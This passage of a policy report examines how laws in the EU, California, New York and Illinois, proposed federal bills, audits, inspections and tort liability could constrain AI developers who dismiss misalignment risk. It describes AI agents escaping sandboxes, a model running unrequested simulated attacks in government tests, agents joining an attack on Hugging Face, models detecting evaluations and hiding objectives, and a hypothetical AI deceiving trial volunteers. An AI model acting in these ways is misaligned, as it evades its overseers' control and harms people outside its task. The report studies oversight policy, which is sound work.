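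The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict or recall it. These powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how strictly the Commission will interpret words like "appropriate". Enforcement also depends on staffing, because a regulator with too few experts would have to accept most of the justifications it received. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs of the drafting groups supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

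### California and New York: write a framework and keep to it

The two American laws build on the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing voluntarily. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. xAI faced no penalty under its own promises when it released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, but such a release would be a violation today.

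Both laws cover misalignment. They define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few ways. One is the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The framework must also describe how the company manages risks from models it uses internally, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. A bank's purchasing contract would not cover that internal use.

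The companies decide what the framework contains, but it must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model is dangerous, the protections it applies, and its use of outside assessors. SB 53 doesn't specify a threshold, a test or a number of days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't specify how thorough those assessments must be.

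New York copied most of these rules and tightened some. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects. The state must approve any departure from the quarterly schedule. A new office, DIGIT, can write further rules and consider extra reporting requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

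New York also requires large developers to register. It opened a portal on 10 November 2026, and they must sign up by 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. A week after the portal opened, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models.

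The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A court could then have overruled a developer's decision to release. The 2026 amendment replaced that text and dropped the ban.

### Promising little and keeping the promise

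Suppose both chief executives from the earlier example write frameworks for California. The worried one promises to run ten weeks of disguised tests for loss of control, use two outside evaluators, and withhold release while any sandbox escape remains unexplained. The dismissive one promises to run a recognised public test before each release. His threshold for concern is a model that copies itself to an outside server and runs there for 30 days without help. He says he will consult outside experts "where useful".

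A competitor launches a similar agent during her seventh week of testing. She stops the tests and releases hers, which breaks her own framework and exposes her company to a penalty of up to $1 million. He releases his agent after an afternoon's testing, knowing far less about it than she knows about hers. He has still complied in full, because the law punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks and he followed his.

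Her lawyers will see this before she publishes anything and will advise her to promise less. If she has already published, both states let a company change the document if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and comply with this rule by publishing the revised document with a one-page justification.

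Even a dismissive framework must meet a minimum standard. The company must address all ten subjects, and the Attorney General can sue if it fails to publish a "compliant document". A framework that didn't address models evading oversight would probably fail that test. One with a single weak paragraph on the subject might pass in California, but New York would have a better argument against it because its law includes the words "in detail". Courts would have to decide how little detail is enough.

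The rule on false statements also limits what the chief executive can say. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were "reasonable under the circumstances". If he announced, without having tested his agent, that it could never evade control, his sincerity would show good faith but not that the statement was reasonable. He can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim, such as that the agent passed a named test. Still, this rule holds him to a standard independent of his beliefs, while the duty to write a framework mostly does not.

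A binding framework has some advantages over a voluntary one. A company that promises outside tests can't quietly skip them when a deadline approaches, and the published text lets customers and journalists compare developers. Binding frameworks help most when a company takes the risk seriously but is tempted to skip precautions, and they do little when a company never saw the need for the tests.

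### When does a bad sign become an incident?

Neither American law would require either company to report the agent's escape. A "critical safety incident" means loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, or tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury. It can also mean a model deceiving its developer to subvert the controls on it, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agent in the story used a gap in its sandbox, and nobody was hurt. If it had also concealed what it did, the chief executive, who thinks catastrophic risk is close to zero, would have had to judge whether that risk had materially increased.

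The reporting deadlines in California and New York have different starting points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and a developer who sincerely reads the log as a software fault may never discover one. New York's 72 hours also start when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If those facts would convince a reasonable person, the developer must report within 72 hours, even if he isn't convinced himself. For a dismissive developer, this wording probably matters more than the twelve days between the two deadlines.

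Europe's Code requires a company to file an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one was injured. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The rule might well apply if the outside machine that the agent entered belonged to another company, although someone would have to decide whether the breach was "serious".

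### How large are the fines?

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the heavier duties cover. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a hundred times the threshold, it is 0.002%, or about ten minutes' revenue. New York's $3 million penalty for a later violation is about half an hour's revenue for that company, while a penalty of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion.

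The testing programme imagined earlier in this report cost $500 million. A dismissive developer that expects no benefit from the tests will compare that cost with the expected fine. Under a European maximum fine of $1.5 billion, it should run the tests if it sees more than a one-in-three chance of a full fine for skipping them, whatever it believes about misalignment. In California, a developer certain to be caught would still save $499 million by skipping the tests and paying a $1 million fine for a single violation. Skipping them would be a violation only if the developer's own framework had promised the tests.

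The amendment cut New York's penalties to a tenth of the original $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original penalties would have been small against revenue of $50 billion. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have tied penalties to the cost of computing, so they would have grown with the models. DIGIT can charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failure to file New York's disclosure statement.

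Small fines can be enough when compliance is cheap. Publishing a document and filling in a form cost a large company almost nothing, and few would defy a state government to avoid it. A lawsuit by an Attorney General would also bring bad publicity and might worry customers, and losing a large customer can cost a company far more than any of these fines. Anthropic says that being excluded by the Pentagon cost it billions of dollars, more than a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation. But the fines are too small to make a company run expensive tests it sees no point in, or delay a valuable release.

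### Why leave so much to the developer?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, argues for California's approach. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in methods that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. The companies also hold much of the expertise. SB 53 therefore relies on them to design their own precautions and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Officials can use what they learn to write stricter rules later.

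This argument is serious, especially for misalignment, because models can now often detect the tests meant to catch it. A bad official test could do more harm than none. If California had written a particular test into law in 2025, the worried chief executive might have had to spend time on a test she knew to be useless. The dismissive one would have run it in an afternoon, passed, and been able to say that the state had found his agent safe.

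Some people who worked on the report now have an interest in how the law works. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. They did the work before these moves, and readers can judge the argument without relying on who made it.

Its weakness is that the evidence comes from developers who look for it. An official can verify the dismissive chief executive's true claim that his agent passed a public test he ran, but that is almost no evidence of whether the agent would evade control. The worried company tests for ten weeks, finds the escape and publishes a summary of it. An official who compares the two reports might conclude that that company's agent is the dangerous one. The annual summary of company-reported incidents that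 California will publish from January 2027 could have the same bias.

Employees could correct some of this, since SB 53 protects safety staff who warn of a "specific and substantial danger". But it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and a company that sees no risk will hire few of them. Officials could also ask why one developer has found nothing when several others, with similar models, have found the same problem, but SB 53 doesn't let them order the developer to run the missing test.

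Ziosi and her colleagues write that SB 53 is not enough, and that California must strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Europe's Code partly avoids the problem of rules becoming outdated by requiring "state-of-the-art" tests without listing them. It also sets conditions for the testing, such as time, access and the use of outsiders. Developers therefore have to keep improving their tests as the field advances, whether or not they think it necessary.

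### Two proposals to take more decisions away

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California released recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. Random Lengths News reports that the state would set mandatory baseline safety standards for every AI company. Companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, and would need verified plans for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Hochul is considering emergency shutdown for New York as well, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

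State standards would address the problem of companies writing their own promises. If the state required ten weeks of tests for loss of control, both chief executives would run them, and the worried one would no longer be at a disadvantage for having promised more. Testing during training would also catch problems while a company was still using the model internally. But the industry's methods for preventing loss of control are still immature, so the first standards, like the bank's contract, would have to specify the work companies must do rather than the result they must achieve.

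The shutdown power would let the state overrule a decision to release only in an emergency. A log showing one escape from a sandbox that the company has since repaired is unlikely to qualify as one. These are recommendations, so they bind nobody unless California adopts them.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft of a federal bill, one of several competing proposals, that Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress. Anthropic based the draft on a framework that would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review the developers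 and would have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or with damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model.

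In extreme cases, this would give the final decision to somebody who neither built the model nor stands to profit from it. Leaving the request to one department also avoids giving several agencies a veto each. However, the legal standard would be very hard to meet for misalignment. The department would have to show that escape was a near-term danger, and the evidence would usually look like the log in our example, which reasonable engineers read in two ways. The dismissive chief executive would probably win by telling the judge that he had closed the gap in the sandbox.

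The two proposals could also conflict. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it might displace the standards that Newsom wants California to set. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, including Anthropic, and would reach developers that avoid California. But if Congress passed the bill as drafted, a state that wanted to order a shutdown on weaker evidence might lose much of the testing and reporting that would provide that evidence.

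## Who checks the developer's work, and who chooses the checker?

An official who sees only what a developer reports can't tell a safe model from one that nobody has tested properly. Outside checks might solve this. In 2026, Illinois required them for the largest developers, California set up a voluntary scheme, and members of Congress proposed a national one. How much any of these would affect a developer that dismisses concerns about misalignment depends on what the outsider has to examine.

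An audit, in the narrow sense, compares what a company did with what it promised or had a duty to do. An evaluation examines what the model itself can do and tends to do. Suppose the dismissive chief executive's safety framework promises one public test before each release. An auditor checks the record, sees that the test came before the release, and reports that the chief executive kept his promise. An evaluator spends weeks giving the agent difficult tasks and finds the log of its escape from the sandbox. An audit can expose a dishonest or disorganised developer, but since this one is neither, only the evaluator can find something that contradicts what he believes about his agent.

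*SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an AI auditing bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives an example from before modern AI. In the 1980s, American Airlines let other airlines use its flight-booking program. Outsiders who examined the search results found that the program put American's own flights at the top, even when they were longer or more expensive. An auditor who compared the program with company policy would have found no fault, because favoring American's flights was the policy. The airline's president defended the practice in a congressional investigation as the competitive reason for building the system.

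### What Illinois will check from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act mostly follows California's SB 53. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and likewise requires each large developer to write and follow a safety framework.

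From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first meets the thresholds, whichever is later, a company must also hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor needs experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but it can't make the fee depend on the findings.

The auditor may see everything "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary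 and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, as in New York. Only the Attorney General can sue.

This is an audit of compliance. The Act doesn't require the auditor to run the model or judge whether the framework is any good. The audit therefore has the same weakness as California's law. The dismissive company gets a clean report because it kept its modest promise, while the worried one gets a critical report because it cut its ten weeks of tests short.

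An auditor might be able to go further, because the audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the framework duties, and that section includes the same rule on false statements as the California and New York laws. If the dismissive chief executive has announced that his agent cannot evade control, and the auditor finds the log of its escape, the auditor could report a possible violation. But the auditor would first have to form an opinion about the agent, and one who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to avoid doing so.

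Other states may copy Illinois. A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly on 29 July 2026 would add third-party verification of compliance to the state's rules for frontier developers.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious kind of checking in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it, and every developer must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that lets its clients miss the target. Legislators then don't have to write technical rules, and rewrite them every year, for systems they understand less well than the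 developers do.

The scheme needs a measurable outcome. A government could count self-driving car crashes and see which private regulator's clients had the most. It can't do this with loss of control, because the disasters it wants to prevent have not happened. If no client of a private regulator has ever caused a catastrophe, the regulator may have good methods or may have been lucky.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, adapts the idea. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and it was still pending in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill separates audits from evaluations. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois.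 A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce.

The verifier would judge both whether the developer had followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The verifier, and not only the developer, would therefore have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Weil's earlier example has an expected gain of $50 billion and $80 quadrillion at stake. A developer who puts the risk at one in a billion expects $80 million of harm and would consider the release worthwhile. A verifier who puts it at one in a million expects $80 billion of harm and would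 have to call the precautions inadequate if the company's gain were the only benefit.

The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the review would cover models used only inside the company. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response to the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether that response was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

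Under this bill, the dismissive chief executive could no longer set the log aside by calling it a sandbox fault. The verifier might reject that explanation and recommend retraining the agent. The chief executive would have to answer in writing, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day if he didn't. But the bill doesn't plainly require him to carry out the recommendation, though the Department of Commerce could add that requirement in its regulations. A single escape that hurt nobody would hardly count as an imminent catastrophe, so he could probably still ship on the planned date.

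The bill would also override state rules on auditing frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois Act among the laws affected. If Congress passes the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits may never begin.

### California's voluntary scheme

California's SB 813 originally offered developers legal protection in exchange for certification, according to the official summaries of its successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In an early version, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If somebody sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Later versions dropped this presumption and created a state commission to write safety standards for auditors.

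Amendments of 24 August also removed the commission and the state standards, and made clear that no developer had to hire a verifier. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* had already reported that the bill failed this session, but Governor Newsom signed the amended version on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set up a process for choosing and regulating verification organisations. A companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

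The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a voluntary framework, and a developer who thinks misalignment is science fiction has no reason to volunteer. The law could still affect him through his customers. The bank from the earlier example, which wanted to name an outside evaluator in its contract, could choose from a list of approved evaluators.

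A list of approved auditors could also help solve the shortage of auditors, which has defeated audit requirements in stronger bills. SB 53 lost its requirement for yearly audits, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted several other AI bills that lost similar clauses in the legislature. Business groups opposing AB 1405 argued that the supply of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no settled standards or professional rules. They had a point, but few people will train as auditors while nobody has to hire them. A state that approves auditors before it requires audits may help the profession grow, but developers could ignore the auditors for several years.

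### When the company pays its own checker

In Illinois, the developer picks its auditor, while under the federal bill it would pick from a list of licensed verifiers. AI Frontiers objects that a verifier that depends on developers for its fees has a financial reason not to be strict. It would prefer compulsory insurance, because an insurer that misjudges the risk stands to lose its own money.

The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for the new system, which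 ran for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team re-measured a random sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest plants making most of the cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't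 show how much each contributed.

| | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Does anyone check the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Rarely |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Yes, on a random sample |
| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | The Act doesn't require it |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer, under rules still to come | The government may order a repeat |

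Illinois bans the crudest arrangement, a fee that depends on the audit's result. But the Gujarat auditors knew what their clients wanted even without such a fee. A company that dislikes a strict auditor can still hire another one the following year.

Unreliable audits are harder to detect in AI than they were in Gujarat. The auditors there wrote down false numbers, which a second person with the same instrument could catch. No instrument measures the risk of losing control of a model, and honest experts' estimates of it differ widely. A developer who dismisses the risk therefore doesn't need to corrupt anyone. He can hire a competent evaluator who sincerely agrees that a model's escape from a sandbox is a routine engineering problem. Rules against financial interests won't prevent this, because the evaluator needs no financial interest in the developer to share his opinion.

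Assigning evaluators at random would deal with both problems, since a developer could choose neither a compliant evaluator nor a like-minded one. But the draw might select an alarmist or someone who knows little about the model, and over the years it would give more outsiders access to valuable secrets. A regulator could reduce these risks by drawing from a short list of qualified evaluators and letting the developer challenge an assignment for a stated reason.

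Paying evaluators centrally would be easier to arrange. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, suggests using government money or a common fund so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. The framework would also let evaluators publish their disagreement with a developer's own risk estimate.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat of losing a licence. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. This gives the verifier a reason to raise problems, but only if it expects the government to discover them. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that injured or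 killed somebody. Few firms might take the work without this protection, since one lawsuit could ruin them, but it also means that a merely careless verifier would risk little more than its licence.

### Inspections that no employer asked for

A government can also send its own inspectors. California's workplace safety agency has long chosen some companies in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compares 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that could have been chosen but were not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales or employment, or drove companies out of business.

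The average result improved even though the employers had not invited the inspectors and some presumably thought their workplaces were already safe enough. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to impose safety practices on developers who dismiss misalignment, and the lack of visible economic damage weakens the argument that outside checks must hold an industry back. But a workplace inspector who finds an unguarded saw knows the danger and can order the employer to fit a guard, whereas AI inspectors have no agreed list of hazards and remedies for misalignment. The inspections also took far less time than a serious evaluation of a frontier model, so the finding on costs may not apply to AI.

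### What evaluators can see now

Most evaluators see what developers choose to show them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's anti-hacking filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*) that in 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a simulated attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who believed that his model stayed within its instructions would find this result hard to dismiss. But no British law requires developers to give the institute access to their models. The European Commission, by contrast, can evaluate a model without the provider's consent.

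METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help, also depends on developers' cooperation. It had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025, less than a third of the time the worried chief executive set aside. OpenAI gave METR more inside information for its assessment of GPT-5 later that year, but the company's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

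An evaluator with deeper access can explain more. METR also investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. A developer who attributes the escape to a sandbox fault explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. METR's account of the agents' behaviour and reasoning helps explain their motives.

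In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators more access by embedding them in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company for months could follow a model through training instead of first seeing it shortly before release. However, the pledges are voluntary, and they come from companies whose leaders already say they worry about losing control of AI.

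More time and access won't help without people who can use them, and the FRONTIER Act seems written with a shortage in mind. Its requirement that developers hire a verifier would start no sooner than a year after the government licensed one with room for a client. Many people with the right skills work for developers or used to. Testing is hard even for skilled evaluators, because models can often detect when they are being tested.

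*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, suggests how much an auditor's access to a model matters. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Four teams are too few to settle much, and a goal planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

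A regulator could use the same method to test evaluators before licensing them. It would give each one several models, some with a planted fault and some without, and see who found the faults and who raised false alarms. This would partly serve the same purpose as the re-measuring in Gujarat, because the regulator would know the right answers. It would also show whether an evaluator who shares the dismissive chief executive's opinions can still find a misaligned model.

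## Does the threat of a lawsuit move a developer who expects no accident?

Audits and inspections are meant to catch a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, mostly applies afterwards. It leaves all four decisions to the developer, who has to pay if they turn out badly.

The threat of a lawsuit can prevent harm only by changing what a company does before an accident, and at that stage the company relies on its own forecast of whether one will happen. A court would later ask what a reasonable company would have done, and would care little about what the developer believed. A chief executive who thinks a rogue agent is science fiction might still see no reason to spend money on preventing one, even if the company would be certain to lose in court after an accident.

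### The haystack and the tugboats

Most lawsuits over accidents rest on negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In a dispute about a haystack, English judges settled whose idea of "reasonable" counts. A farmer named Menlove had stacked his hay near his neighbour Vaughan's cottages. Damp hay can heat up until it catches fire. Opinions differed on whether this stack would, but people warned Menlove for five weeks. He said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned down.

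In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), Menlove's lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment and shouldn't suffer because it was poor. The court rejected this argument and held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence, because a standard that followed each person's own judgment would vary as much as the length of people's feet.

The dismissive chief executive would face the same test. According to Lawfare, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including the strangers whom the bank's contract, discussed earlier, did not protect. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, regards negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today (Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

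A developer that is sued can't fully defend itself by showing that it did what every other developer did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case in which tugboats lost their barges in a storm. A working radio would have brought a weather warning. Few tug owners supplied one, but the court still found the tugs at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. Published safety frameworks are evidence of common practice, and common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive because a whole industry can be careless.

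A lawsuit over misalignment would be harder to win than the one against the tug owners, who could have bought a working radio. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the victim must point to an established precaution that would have prevented the injury, and for misalignment there may not be one. Legislators could make the victim's task easier. As Weil told Filan on AXRP, ignoring official guidelines is evidence of a company's negligence, and breaking a binding safety rule makes the company automatically negligent.

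### What the developer expects to save

Suppose the dismissive chief executive can buy a $20 million monitoring system that would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. If his company has to pay for any accident, the system would save it 0.8% of $10 billion, or $80 million, in expected damages. A court that compared this saving with the system's price would probably find him negligent for not buying it.

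But the developer believes the risk is 100 times smaller, so he expects the system to save him only $0.8 million and doesn't buy it. Damages would have to be 25 times higher, at $250 billion, before he thought it was worth the price.

| Developer's estimate of the risk | It can pay the full $10 billion | It has only $2 billion to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1%, falling to 0.2%) | $80 million | $16 million |
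| 100 times too low | $0.8 million | $0.16 million |

The right-hand column shows a second problem, which is that a company with $2 billion to lose can't pay more than that. Even with the correct estimate, it expects to save only $16 million, so it declines. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Multiplying the damages by 25 wouldn't change this company's decision, because the original $10 billion would already bankrupt it.

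Liability works better for accidents that the chief executive does expect. Victims suffer the same loss whether an agent broke into their network because its sandbox was faulty or because its training rewarded breaking in. If he thinks such incidents come from bad sandboxes, as LeCun does, he has a reason to build better ones. Better sandboxes would also contain a misaligned agent, unless it could get around them. But he still has no reason to pay for ten weeks of disguised tests, which make sense only if the agent might be inclined to escape.

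Lawyers could also influence a chief executive who expects no accident. Ramakrishnan points out that under a negligence rule, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection from ruin. The lawyer can base this advice on an opinion about juries without having one about misalignment. But the advice will do little to persuade the chief executive if he is sure that no case will reach a jury.

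### Would stricter liability help?

Strict liability makes a defendant pay whether or not it was careful. It applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities, and Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way, because he thinks negligence law is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he should have been driving such a large vehicle at all. Weil expects courts in AI negligence cases to likewise examine a developer's tests and safeguards, but not whether it should have released the model.

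Ramakrishnan disagrees. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and he sees no reason why releasing a model should be different. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers instead claimed they had taken reasonable precautions. He is probably right that a jury would hear a negligence case over a model's release, though a drug company has usually run trials that reveal the harm, and a developer that skipped its tests has no comparable results.

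The choice between strict liability and negligence makes very little difference to a dismissive developer. Under strict liability, the monitoring system saves the company $80 million. Under negligence it could save $100 million, because a company that has taken reasonable care doesn't pay for the remaining 0.2% risk either. The dismissive chief executive divides both figures by 100 and gets $0.8 million and $1 million, far below the system's $20 million price.

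The choice between strict liability and negligence matters more to a developer who has the right estimate but too little money. With $2 billion to lose, it expects to save $16 million under strict liability and $20 million under negligence, which is just enough to cover the cost. Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it picks whichever release earns more. Under negligence, the company might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care if it chose the safer release. Negligence has this advantage only if victims can prove that a careless company was negligent, which can be slow and expensive.

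Product liability covers injuries from defective products, and some forms are strict. American courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if it is a product, Ramakrishnan notes, product liability wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. Negligence law covers internal use, but it rarely compensates purely financial losses. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauded a customer, the customer might have no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by requiring developers to take care that their agents don't do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

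He also proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. That would make lawsuits cheaper to bring, but it would do little to persuade a developer who expects no malfunction.

### Paying for the disaster that didn't happen

No court can award damages after human extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before compensating their families. Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks when something smaller goes wrong, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter.

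Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. A more capable system that was just as willing to deceive people to get a job done might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. Weil would therefore make the developer pay for the patients' injuries and for having risked a catastrophe.

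He sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages $S$ would be

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

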